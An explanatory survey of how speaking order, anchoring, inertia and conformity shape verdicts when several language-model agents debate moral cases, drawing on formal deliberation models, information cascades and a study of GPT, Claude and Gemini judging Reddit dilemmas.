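# Speaking order, anchoring and conformity when language models discuss moral questions

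## How a simulated moral discussion works and what it is supposed to fix

In a simulated moral discussion, several instances of a language model receive the same moral case, exchange answers over one or more rounds, and produce a group verdict. Researchers use these discussions to study how models handle contested questions, and some offer them as an aid to people who have to decide such questions. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, presents one such aid, ADEPT, in which a panel of model personas debates medical dilemmas. The personas include a deontologist, who judges acts by duties, a consequentialist, who judges them by results, and a disability rights advocate. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, the system logs every prompt, rebuttal and vote so that a hospital ethics board could replay the debate and see where values conflicted.

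Here, an *agent* is one instance of a language model taking part in a discussion, and several agents may run on the same model. A *verdict* is the option that an agent or a group chooses on a case. The *protocol* is the set of rules for who speaks when, who sees what, how long the discussion lasts and what counts as the result.

### Why one model can give two verdicts

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token it could write next, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. This drawing is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much room it leaves for chance. As Real Python, a programming tutorial site, explains, the software divides each score by the temperature before converting it into a probability. With zᵢ for the score of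 token i and T for the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model gives its verdict as a single token, and "yes" has a score of 2 while "no" has a score of 1. At temperature 1, the model answers "yes" 73% of the time. Halving the temperature raises that to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Real answers are more complicated because the verdict often follows a paragraph of reasoning, and one unlikely word early on can change everything after it.

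Runs at temperature 0 usually aren't identical in practice, though in theory they should be. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order of addition. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns developers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Some users can no longer lower the temperature at all, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs them to leave it out of their requests.

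On most cases, a model's moral verdict rarely changes from one run to the next. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) put 2,939 everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" to four models three times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time in 96.1% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 86.6%. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), the verdicts of five frontier models varied across three samples on 0 to 7 of 100 scenarios, depending on the model and its settings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers to identical prompts sent days or weeks apart. The answers matched 97.5% and 98.8% of the time for two Claude models, but only 85.6% for a third model, Luna.

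Models' moral ratings quickly become less stable as temperature rises, according to *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that changing the temperature shifted one model's violation rate in an insider-trading scenario by up to 48 percentage points. But the rate also differed by 3 to 10 points between repeated batches of 300 samples at the same temperature, and lowering the temperature did not reduce these differences. Some of this variation is sampling error, since a rate near 50% estimated from 300 samples has a standard error of almost 3 points.

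The changes cluster in morally ambiguous cases, where a person would most want a second opinion. Sampling is only one source of them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the same disputes from a different narrative point of view and saw 24.3% of verdicts change; asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8%. A single answer from a single model therefore depends partly on random sampling and partly on how someone asked the question, and a discussion might reduce that arbitrariness.

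### How agents discuss a case

Each agent receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before it receives the case. The system prompt in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's (2025) *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* described the task and the debate format, defined five possible verdicts and limited explanations to two paragraphs. It made finding the correct verdict the top priority and allowed agents to change their minds, but not merely for the sake of consensus.

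The agents communicate through a program that collects their answers in a transcript and gives it to them for their next turn. In each round, every agent takes a turn. The program also applies a stopping rule. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ended a debate as soon as all verdicts matched, or after four rounds, and recorded "no consensus" if the agents still disagreed. Other designs run for a fixed number of rounds. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), committees of five agents went through 20 rounds, and each agent stated an argument and its preferences among three policy options every time. A group that has not reached consensus can still decide by vote.

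An invented case shows how much a discussion can depend on which answers each agent reads. Mara promises to feed her neighbour's cat for a week. On the fourth day a friend offers her a concert ticket, so she gives the key to a reliable teenager from downstairs, who feeds the cat. The neighbour finds out and is furious that a stranger was in the flat. Suppose three agents are asked separately whether Mara was at fault. Agent A says she was, because the neighbour had trusted her with the key. Agents B and C say she was not, because the cat was fed and nobody was harmed.

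In *synchronous debate*, all agents answer at once in each round and see the others' answers only before the next round. In the first round, the three agents therefore read only the case, and they split two to one for "not at fault". The program then shows everyone all three answers. In the second round, A faces two arguments against its view, while B and C each face one. If A changes its answer and the others keep theirs, the group ends unanimously on "not at fault". B cannot respond to A's change during that round because both answer at the same time.

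In *round-robin debate*, agents speak one after another, and each sees what the others have said before its turn. Suppose A goes first and answers "at fault". B reads the case together with A's point about trust before forming its own answer, and finds the point convincing. C sees two answers of "at fault" and gives the same one. All three verdicts match, so the discussion stops after one round. The argument that nobody came to harm, which two of the three agents would have made on their own, never comes up. If the order were reversed, C's opening answer could just as easily lead the group to "not at fault".

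| Turn | What the agent has read in synchronous debate | What the agent has read in round-robin debate (order A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A, round 1 | The case | The case |
| B, round 1 | The case | The case and A's first answer |
| C, round 1 | The case | The case and the first answers of A and B |
| A, round 2 | The case and all first answers | The case and all first answers |
| B, round 2 | The case and all first answers | The same, plus A's second answer |
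| C, round 2 | The case and all first answers | The same, plus the second answers of A and B |

In round 2, A reads the same kinds of material under either protocol, but the material differs in value because the first answers are three separate opinions under the synchronous protocol, while two of them come from agents that had already read A's answer under the round-robin protocol. This difference affects real models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that, of their three main models, GPT-4.1 was the most resistant to other agents' answers under one protocol and the most influenced by them under the other.

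### Why people expect discussion to help

Researchers first used the method on questions that have right answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of a model solve a problem separately, showed each copy the others' solutions and asked for an updated response. They took the idea from *The Society of Mind* and used the term "society of minds". With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67.0% for one agent to 81.8%. A majority vote among agents that didn't see each other's work reached only 69.0%, so most of the gain came from the exchange. In some cases, the group reached the right answer even though every agent started with a wrong one.

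That result supports the hope that agents will expose one another's errors. On a moral case, an agent can likewise overlook a fact or misread who promised what, and another agent can point it out. Another hope is that a group will pool reasons. ADEPT gives its personas different ethical outlooks so that the panel raises considerations a single persona would leave out. Shimao and colleagues describe, and then challenge, the expectation that a group will be more robust than its members because their individual quirks average out.

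Combining the verdicts of several agents should make the result more consistent from run to run. Suppose an agent clears Mara in 70% of runs and blames her in the rest. Two separate runs then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. If three such agents answer independently and vote, the majority clears her 78% of the time, and two separate votes agree 66% of the time. With eleven agents, two votes agree about 86% of the time. But this gain depends on independence, which is lost once one agent reads another's answer. And because the agents are copies of one model, voting favours their shared *built-in leaning*, the stance the model tends to give when asked alone, whether or not that stance is justified.

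It is also unclear how far the success with arithmetic carries over to moral questions. Du and colleagues could check every changed answer against a key. When agent B changes its mind about Mara, there is no key to show whether it corrected a mistake or just gave in. Du and colleagues described their agents as relatively "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so. Prompts that encouraged more stubbornness led to longer debates and better final answers.

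Moral discussion by machines matters beyond ethics panels because some proposals would have AI follow the conclusions people would reach after ideal reflection, rather than the opinions they hold now. The best-known is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, which *Position* (2026) summarises as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. Nobody can observe such reflection, so a simulated discussion is a tempting substitute. One essay, *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, similarly supports multi-agent debate because it allows something like reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. But if the outcome depends on who spoke first, there may be no single conclusion that people would reach.

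### Anchoring, inertia, conformity and path dependence

*Conformity* is an agent's tendency to adopt a verdict because other agents have expressed it. *Inertia* is its tendency to repeat its own earlier verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate both by fitting a statistical model to debate records. They measure inertia as the increase in the log-odds of a verdict when the agent chose that verdict in the previous round. They measure conformity as the increase for each time the verdict has already appeared in the debate, with separate estimates for earlier rounds and the current one.

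This way of measuring conformity counts verdicts and ignores the arguments for them, so an agent persuaded by a good argument looks the same as one that just goes along with the group. Telling the two apart requires a different experiment, such as one that shows agents the others' verdicts without their reasons.

*Anchoring* means that opinions expressed early have more influence than opinions expressed later. Conformity is enough to produce it in a round-robin debate. In Mara's case, A's opening influences B directly and C both directly and through B. The last speaker in a one-round discussion influences nobody. If there are further rounds, inertia can then preserve the early result.

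*Path dependence* is a broader term. It means that the final verdict depends on speaking order or on chance events in the discussion, even when the case and the participants stay the same. For example, an agent's first sentence is randomly sampled, and an unlucky sample can change the verdict. Synchronous debate removes the first speaker but not the random sampling.

### Agreement within a run and between runs

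*Agreement within a run* is the degree to which the agents in one discussion end with the same verdict. *Agreement between runs* is the probability that two separate discussions of the same case end with the same verdict. The two are easy to confuse, because a unanimous verdict in one discussion makes it seem likely that another discussion would reach the same verdict.

Suppose the agents that clear Mara in 70% of runs speak in turn, and everyone always follows the first speaker. The panel will then be unanimous in every run, but it may blame her in one run and clear her in the next, depending on what the first speaker happens to say. Two runs will reach the same verdict 58% of the time, exactly as often as with one agent answering alone, so the discussion has removed none of the arbitrariness and has made it harder to see. Conversely, a panel that splits two to one in the same direction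 every time is never unanimous, but its majority verdict is perfectly repeatable.

Unanimity is also a poor guide to correctness. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, starting each agent from one participant's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full consensus, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups in a model's chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. When Shao disguised the puzzle by replacing its letters and numbers with ordinary words, the reasoning agents still agreed 98.7% of the time across all 100 groups, and in 74.0% of cases they agreed on a wrong answer. These errors could be detected because the puzzle has a known solution, which a moral question may not have.

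A single run of a discussion can show how much the participants agree within it, but measuring agreement between runs requires repeating the discussion, which costs money. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once to limit the expense, and they acknowledge that individual dilemmas might come out differently on a second run. Shimao and colleagues repeated their discussions and found that committees could diverge between runs even at temperature 0. They warn against treating one persuasive transcript as representative of what a committee would decide.

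## Formal models in which the first speaker has more influence

In several mathematical models of group discussion, the first speaker influences the outcome more than anyone else, even though every participant follows a reasonable rule for changing their mind. A verdict that depends on speaking order therefore does not prove that any participant reasoned badly. These models contain no arguments, personalities or language, so any order effect in them must come from the procedure and the rule.

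### Why simultaneous updating cannot produce anchoring

A standard model of consensus comes from Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner. Each member of a group starts with a number, such as an estimate or a probability, and gives every member (including itself) a weight for how much that member's opinion should count. Each member's weights add up to one. In every round, all members replace their numbers with a weighted average of everyone's numbers from the round before. If x(k) is the list of opinions after round k and W is the table of weights, then:

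x(k) = W x(k−1)

Lehrer and Wagner proved that the numbers converge on a single value as long as the weights connect the whole group.

Suppose three participants rate from 0 to 100 how much Mara is to blame for passing her neighbour's key to a teenager. A says 90, while B and C both say 20. If each participant then adopts the average of all three ratings, weighted equally, they all reach 43.3 after one round, whatever order they are listed in. Unequal weights would give some participants more influence, but that influence wouldn't depend on their place in the list. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018) conclude in *Anchoring in Deliberations* that this averaging model cannot be used to study anchoring, because all members update at the same time and nobody speaks first. The same applies to the Hegselmann-Krause model, in which people average only with those whose opinions are already close to theirs.

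### Three equals who speak in turn

In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's own model, participants announce their numbers one at a time, and everyone else updates after each announcement. In the simplest version, participants consider one another equally reliable, so each listener moves halfway towards every number announced. This rule follows the philosopher Adam Elga's "equal weight view" of how to respond when an equally competent person disagrees with you.

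With starting numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ and the order A, B, C, the first round goes as follows:

| | A's number | B's number | C's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| After A speaks | x₁ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (x₁ + x₃)/2 |
| After B speaks | (3x₁ + x₂)/4 | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (2x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/4 |
| After C speaks | (5x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)/8 | (4x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃)/8 | (4x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃)/8 |

A is the only speaker who announces an opinion that no one else has influenced. Half of B's announced number comes from A. Half of C's also comes from A, and only a quarter comes from C's own starting view.

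If the group repeats the round in the same order, the three numbers converge on (4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)/7. Averaging the numbers in the last row of the table with weights of 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C gives the same value. A full round therefore leaves this weighted average unchanged while moving the three numbers closer together, so it must be their limit.

For Mara, the consensus is 60 when the speaking order is A, B, C and 30 when it is C, B, A. If anything above 50 counts as "at fault", the same three people with the same opinions blame her in the first order and clear her in the second.

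This agrees with Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's general result. They prove that a group of n equals always reaches a consensus, and that the weight of the i-th speaker's starting opinion is proportional to 2^(n−i), so each speaker has twice the weight of the next. For three speakers the shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. In a group of ten, the first speaker has 512/1023 of the weight, slightly more than the other nine combined, and the last has 1/1023. They point out that a round of turn-taking in effect generates a Lehrer-Wagner table of weights. The weights in this table are unequal even though every participant regards the others as equals.

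The effect is smaller when listeners move less towards what they hear. If each listener moves a fraction a of the way towards every announced number, each speaker has (1 − a) times the weight of the previous one. With a = 0.1, the three speakers have 37%, 33% and 30% of the total weight. These shares become equal only as a approaches zero, where speakers no longer influence each other. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove a version of this result for small departures from the halfway rule. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which researchers have fitted to language-model discussions, adds a permanent attachment to each participant's starting opinion.

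### Speakers who differ in reliability

Real groups are rarely made up of equals, so the full model gives each participant two kinds of reliability. First-order reliability is the ability to find the right value, and second-order reliability is the ability to judge the first-order reliability of others. A participant with perfect second-order reliability judges others exactly, while one with none guesses a random number between 0 and 1. Second-order reliability improves from round to round as participants hear one another's reasons, which is the only role reasons have in the model.

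Participants sort themselves and others into high, medium and low reliability. A listener moves halfway towards the number given by a speaker in the same class, three quarters of the way if the speaker is one class higher, and a quarter of the way if the speaker is one class lower. A low-reliability listener adopts a high-reliability speaker's number, and a high-reliability listener ignores a low-reliability speaker's.

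Hartmann and Rafiee Rad had no formula for these mixed groups, so they ran 100,000 simulated discussions for each setting and counted how often the consensus was closest to a given speaker's starting number. A participant with a reliability of 0.85 had much more influence when speaking first than in the middle or last. Even a first speaker with a reliability of only 0.6 still anchored the group when everyone else had 0.9. Better second-order reliability reduced the influence of a poor first speaker and increased that of a good one, because the others could judge the speaker's reliability more accurately.

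Hartmann and Rafiee Rad searched thoroughly but found no established evidence of this effect in human groups, only anecdotes and some suggestive work on company boards. They offered the model as a reason to run experiments.

### Speaking first compared with having the most influence

Many discussions are about which option to prefer, and a number cannot always express such a preference. *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, simulates groups of 3 to 99 participants who rank three options, with ties allowed. Each participant starts with one of the 13 possible rankings, drawn at random. Participants announce their rankings in a fixed order for up to five rounds, and a series of pairwise majority votes then determines the group's ranking.

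After each announcement, every listener switches to the ranking r that minimises

w · d(announced, r)² + (1 − w) · d(own, r)²

where d is the distance between two rankings and w is the speaker's weight, a random number between 0 and 1 that is the same for all listeners. Suppose the options are that Mara apologises, pays for a new lock or does nothing. A prefers the apology to the lock, B prefers the lock to the apology, and both put doing nothing last. If A speaks with a weight of one half, B moves to the ranking in between, which treats the apology and the lock as equally good.

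In groups of three, the first speaker's initial ranking was the closest to the group's final ranking, or tied for closest, in about 54% of runs. The figure for participants who neither spoke first nor had the highest weight was 25.4%. In groups of 26 or more, the figures were 35–37% for first speakers and about 8% for these other participants.

Having the highest weight was a bigger advantage than speaking first only in the smallest groups. The highest-weighted participant's initial ranking was closest to the outcome in 63.6% of three-person runs but in only 32.2% of seven-person runs, where the first speaker's was closest more often. In large groups, having the highest weight gave almost no advantage, partly because the highest of fifty random weights is barely higher than the second highest. But weight had little effect in general. Going from no weight to full weight brought the outcome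 only 1.9 percentage points closer to a participant's initial ranking, on a scale where 100 is the maximum distance, while speaking first brought it 21.7 points closer.

Speaking first and having a high weight reinforce each other. Going first didn't help a speaker with zero weight. In groups of 23 or more, a first speaker who also had the highest weight came closest to the outcome every time. The advantage of speaking early shrinks quickly down the order. In groups of 51, the second speaker was 10.5 points closer to the outcome than the last speaker, the third 4.8 and the fourth 1.5. After that, position made no difference. Each of these gaps is at most about half the one before, much as in the three-person calculation.

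### Which assumptions produce the effect

The effect is much smaller when the participants are less conciliatory. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues made them "immodest", so that nobody gave a speaker more weight than they gave their own opinion, the advantage of speaking first fell from about 21 points to 4.7 on the study's main distance measure. This smaller advantage was still five times the advantage of having the highest weight.

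Keeping the same speaking order in every round matters much less. Rafiee Rad and colleagues argue that reshuffling the order would change little, because everyone has already moved towards the first speaker before the second round. The three-person calculation supports this, since A's starting opinion makes up at least half of every participant's number after one round, and later averaging can't lower it below that. If the group reverses the order from the second round onwards, A's share of the consensus drops only from 57% to 52%.

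Anchoring depends most on people revising their opinions before they first state them. If everyone waited to revise until all the starting opinions were known, there would be no anchoring. Rafiee Rad and colleagues consider such waiting unrealistic, even for idealised people, but synchronous debate enforces it for language models.

It is also questionable to call these participants fully rational, as Rafiee Rad and colleagues do, because they count some opinions twice. When B announces 55 in Mara's case, C has already moved towards A's 90. B reached 55 by moving halfway towards A, so when C moves halfway towards B, C counts A's opinion a second time. A more careful listener would remember the 90, work out that B must have started at 20, and give all three starting opinions equal weight, which would remove the order effect. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad more cautiously call their participants boundedly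 rational, and they acknowledge that philosophers dispute Elga's conciliatory approach. The averaging models therefore show that order effects can arise among people who are unbiased and open-minded but don't keep track of where opinions came from.

### All possible discussions at once

Leyva Galano (2024), in *Anchoring in deliberations of structured groups*, avoids relying on a disputed updating rule by considering every rule a group might follow. The model represents a discussion as a tree in which each point is a possible combination of the participants' opinions and each branch has a probability of leading to the next combination. During a turn, the speaker's opinion stays fixed while the others may change theirs in any way. The discussion ends when everyone agrees or the rounds run out. Each assignment of probabilities to the branches describes one way a group could behave, and Leyva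 Galano treats all assignments as equally likely.

On average, the first speaker has the advantage. With m possible opinions and n speakers, let p = 1/m^(n−1). The probability that the group agrees on the first speaker's opinion exceeds the probability that it agrees on any other given opinion by an average of

p − p² + p³ − …

with one term for every turn in the discussion. For three speakers, two opinions and one round, that is 1/4 − 1/16 + 1/64, or about 20 percentage points.

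Leyva Galano also asks what share of possible discussions favours the first speaker. In simulations with small numbers of opinions and speakers, the first speaker was ahead in roughly 70% to 96% of randomly drawn trees, depending on the setting. As the number of possible opinions grows, this share approaches 100%, but the advantage shrinks. With three speakers, eight opinions and one round, the first speaker was ahead in 95.5% of trees, by an average of only 1.5 percentage points.

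The first speaker's advantage has a different cause here than in the averaging models. Only the first speaker's opinion cannot change during the first turn, so if the group becomes unanimous in that turn, it must agree on that opinion, and the discussion ends before anyone else speaks. Without this early stopping, the first speaker would have no advantage on average. The result is therefore most relevant to protocols that end a debate as soon as all verdicts match.

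The model doesn't predict how often real discussions favour the first speaker, because it draws trees at random. A group that moves away from every opinion it hears therefore counts as much as one that weighs opinions sensibly. Leyva Galano accepts that anyone who knew the group would consider some trees more likely than others.

### Information cascades

Two economics papers independently showed that order can matter even when participants reason correctly from what they observe: *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). An information cascade starts when a person's best option is to copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

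Suppose the participants have to decide whether the neighbour had told Mara to keep strangers out of the flat. This question has a right answer, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start. Each participant privately receives a clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They answer in turn, and each hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them.

The first participant follows their clue, so the second can infer it from the first answer. If the second participant's own clue disagrees, the two cancel out, and we assume the second participant follows their own. Now suppose both have said "yes". The third participant knows that both clues were "yes". Even if the third clue is "no", it cancels only one of them, and "yes" is still 70% likely. The third participant therefore says "yes" whatever their clue. The fourth learns nothing from that answer and faces the same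 choice as the third, as does everyone afterwards. If the first two answers differ, they cancel out, and the third participant is in the same position as the first.

The first two clues are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases they conflict, and the process starts again with the next pair. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%. A majority vote on 25 independent clues would be wrong less than 2% of the time. A cascade ignores nearly all of that evidence, and adding more participants doesn't make it more accurate.

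The result is worse if participants settle ties by tossing a coin, as in the basic model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. If each clue is correct with probability q, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the probability of a correct cascade as q(q + 1)/(2(1 − q + q²)). For q = 0.7, this is 75.3%, barely better than the 70% for one person with one clue.

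The same evidence can produce opposite results depending on its order. If two right clues come before two wrong ones, everyone gives the right answer, and if the wrong clues come first, everyone gives the wrong one. In both cases, each participant makes the best choice they can for themselves, but those who copy earlier answers deprive later participants of a clue.

Putting the best-informed person first can make this worse. If the first participant's clue is even slightly more accurate than the others', the second participant defers to it, and the whole group relies on that one clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority.

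Cascades depend on participants revealing very little about their clues. If participants could see one another's clues, a large group would almost certainly settle on the right answer. Cascades generally disappear when participants can give finely graded answers, such as an exact probability, because each answer then reveals something about the clue behind it. Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that public evidence weaker than a single participant's clue can break even a long-lasting cascade.

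Language-model agents usually give reasons with their verdicts, which should make cascades less likely. But an agent that has adopted the group's verdict may argue for it and never mention the consideration that would have led it to a different one. More detailed reports aren't enough to prevent anchoring either, since the participants in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model announce exact numbers and still anchor on the first. A synchronous first round, in which all agents answer before seeing each other's answers, prevents both problems.

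### What "wrong" means when nobody knows the right answer

A cascade about the neighbour's instructions can be wrong because that question has a correct answer. Neill considers the cascade model clearly appropriate for questions of this kind, such as which urn a ball came from, but whether Mara was at fault may be a different kind of question.

Even so, if there is a right answer about Mara's blame and two speaking orders lead to opposite verdicts, one verdict must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. One could also compare the outcome with the group's starting opinions. Their average puts Mara's blame at 43, while the order A, B, C puts it at 60. But this comparison assumes that all three opinions deserve equal weight, and someone who thinks A noticed what the others missed will reject that assumption.

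Rafiee Rad and colleagues hold that when no right answer exists apart from the discussion itself, the value of deliberation lies in fairness and equal participation. An order effect then directly undermines that value, because it gives some participants unearned influence and lets whoever sets the speaking order steer the result.

When a question has a right answer, the harm from giving the first speaker more influence depends on who that speaker is. If the weight the group gives each speaker reliably reflects expertise, letting an expert speak first might improve the outcome. A panel of copies of one model with the same instructions can't benefit in this way, because no copy has more expertise than the others.

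## Everyday dilemmas judged in different speaking orders

Formal models assume a rule for how participants respond to one another, but researchers have to measure how language models do. The most direct measurement on moral questions comes from Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who had three commercial models debate 1,000 disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" under both protocols and in every speaking order. Their study has also appeared as *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025) and, in a workshop version, as *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*.

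### The cases and the debates

People use the forum to describe a conflict in their lives and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The agents had to answer with exactly one of the forum's five verdicts, given here in politer words:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| At fault | The narrator is to blame |
| Not at fault | The other party is to blame |
| Everyone at fault | Both parties are to blame |
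| Nobody at fault | Neither party is to blame |
| Not enough information | The post omits details that would settle the question |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272 posts from January to March 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. For each post, they took up to 100 comments, sorted them by verdict, and calculated how evenly the commenters were divided. They kept the 1,000 posts that divided commenters most evenly. The models are therefore likely to disagree and revise their verdicts more often on these posts than on ordinary ones.

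The three models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash ("GPT", "Claude" and "Gemini"), all at temperature 1. Each pair debated every case synchronously and in both round-robin orders, and all three models debated every case in all six orders. This made 15 experiments and 15,000 debates of up to four rounds each. About 15,000 more debates involved DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, which anyone can download and run.

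The two protocols used almost the same instructions, but the round-robin version also told each agent its place in the order and that later speakers would see earlier answers.

### When neither agent goes first

In the first round of synchronous debate, two models agreed on these contested cases between half and two thirds of the time.

| Pair | Same verdict in round 1 | No consensus after round 4 | Cases in which each model revised its first verdict |
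|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT hardly ever changed its verdict, and did so against Gemini in only six of 1,000 cases. The table understates the difference between GPT and the other models because its revision rates include cases in which the agents agreed at once. In the debates between Claude and GPT that went to a second round, Claude revised its verdict 83% of the time and GPT 9%. In those between Gemini and GPT, Gemini revised 89% of the time and GPT 1%. When Claude and Gemini disagreed with each other, each revised roughly 70% of the time.

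Synchronous debates with GPT usually ended on GPT's initial verdict. Claude and GPT reached consensus after initially disagreeing in 245 cases. GPT revised its verdict in only 31 cases altogether, so at least 214 of the 245 must have ended on its initial verdict.

GPT was the most lenient of the three models toward the narrators. It chose "not at fault" in 79% of its first-round verdicts in debates with Claude and 85% in debates with Gemini. Claude chose it about 55% of the time and Gemini about 51%, and Gemini blamed only the narrator in about a third of cases. In debates with GPT, Claude most often changed its verdict from "everyone at fault" to "not at fault". Gemini most often changed from "at fault" to "not at fault", which moves all the blame from the narrator to the other party.

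### When one agent hears the other first

In round-robin debate, GPT became the model that gave way. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of the debates between the two ended in the first round, compared with 66% when neither could see the other's answer, so GPT adopted Claude's verdict in about 70% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. In synchronous debate, where GPT gave its own verdict before reading Claude's, it gave way in only 9% of disagreements.

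When Claude spoke first, GPT agreed with its opening answer in nearly nine out of ten cases, and that answer became the panel's verdict. This panel's verdicts could therefore hardly be more repeatable than Claude's own.

With the same two models and cases, the protocol thus largely determined whose opinion prevailed. GPT's prevailed in synchronous debate, and Claude's did when Claude spoke first in a round-robin.

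With the order reversed, so that GPT spoke first, only about 40% of debates ended in the first round, compared with 66% when the agents couldn't see each other's answers. If Claude had ignored GPT's answer, first-round agreement should have stayed near 66%. In about a quarter of all cases, the two would have agreed if they had answered separately, but reading GPT's answer seems to have led Claude to a different verdict.

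Sachdeva and van Nuenen do not explain this drop. Claude may have looked for something to add to or correct in the answer it had just read, or it may have been influenced by the instructions, which told it that it would speak second. In either case, averaging models of deliberation cannot produce this behaviour, because their listeners can only stay where they are or move towards the speaker. Leyva Galano's model does include groups that move away from the opinions they hear, which had seemed one of its less realistic features.

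Gemini behaved like GPT. When Gemini spoke second, after either Claude or GPT, about 90% of debates ended in the first round. In synchronous debate, Gemini agreed with each of them only about 53% of the time.

Speaking first was therefore a great advantage when the model responding was GPT or Gemini, and apparently a handicap when it was Claude. To predict the effect of speaking order, a panel designer would need to know which model was responding.

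### Three models in six orders

When all three models debated in a round-robin, they almost always reached consensus. When Claude opened, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round because both other models repeated its verdict, whichever of them spoke second.

When GPT spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of cases ended with "not at fault", the verdict GPT gave most often. This majority disappeared when Claude spoke second. A likely reason is that when Gemini spoke second, it saw only GPT's verdict and tended to agree, so Claude faced two matching verdicts. When Claude spoke second, it could disagree before Gemini answered, and Gemini saw both sides. GPT also revised its verdicts significantly more often when it spoke immediately after Claude.

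So even an agent that never speaks first can change the outcome by moving one place in the order. The formal models of anchoring also give the second speaker some extra weight, but only because of its position. Here the extra weight also depends on how willing Claude is to contradict the first speaker and how ready the others are to follow Claude.

In one published transcript, for example, the models judge a man in Britain who doesn't want to spend his savings on a trip to Disney World in Florida. His girlfriend calls this a dealbreaker. Gemini speaks first and finds him not at fault. Claude answers that nobody is at fault because the couple simply want different things, and GPT, speaking third, opens by agreeing with Claude. In the second round, all three repeat their verdicts. In the third, Gemini switches to "everyone at fault", a verdict nobody had proposed, arguing that the man could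 have looked harder for a compromise. The others reject this, and in the fourth and last round Gemini adopts their verdict of "nobody at fault".

Gemini gives sensible enough reasons at every step, but it ends up with the verdict that GPT and Claude had expressed six times between them. The transcript can't show whether Gemini changed its verdict because of their reasons or because it was outnumbered, or what GPT would have said if it had spoken before Claude.

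### Measuring inertia and conformity

To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted one statistical model, a multinomial logistic regression, to the verdicts from all their main debates. For every turn, it gives each of the five verdicts a score:

score(v) = θ + φ + α · repeat(v) + γ₁ · earlier(v) + γ₂ · current(v)

- θ is the speaking model's general preference for verdict v over all cases.
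- φ is the pull of the particular case towards v, which is the same for all models.
- α is inertia, and repeat(v) is 1 if the model chose v in the previous round and 0 if it did not.
- γ₁ and γ₂ are conformity to earlier rounds and within the current round, and earlier(v) and current(v) count how often v has appeared in each. In synchronous debate, current(v) is always zero.

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does for token scores at temperature 1. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which that term multiplies the odds of a verdict, so a ratio of 1 means the term has no effect.

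| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

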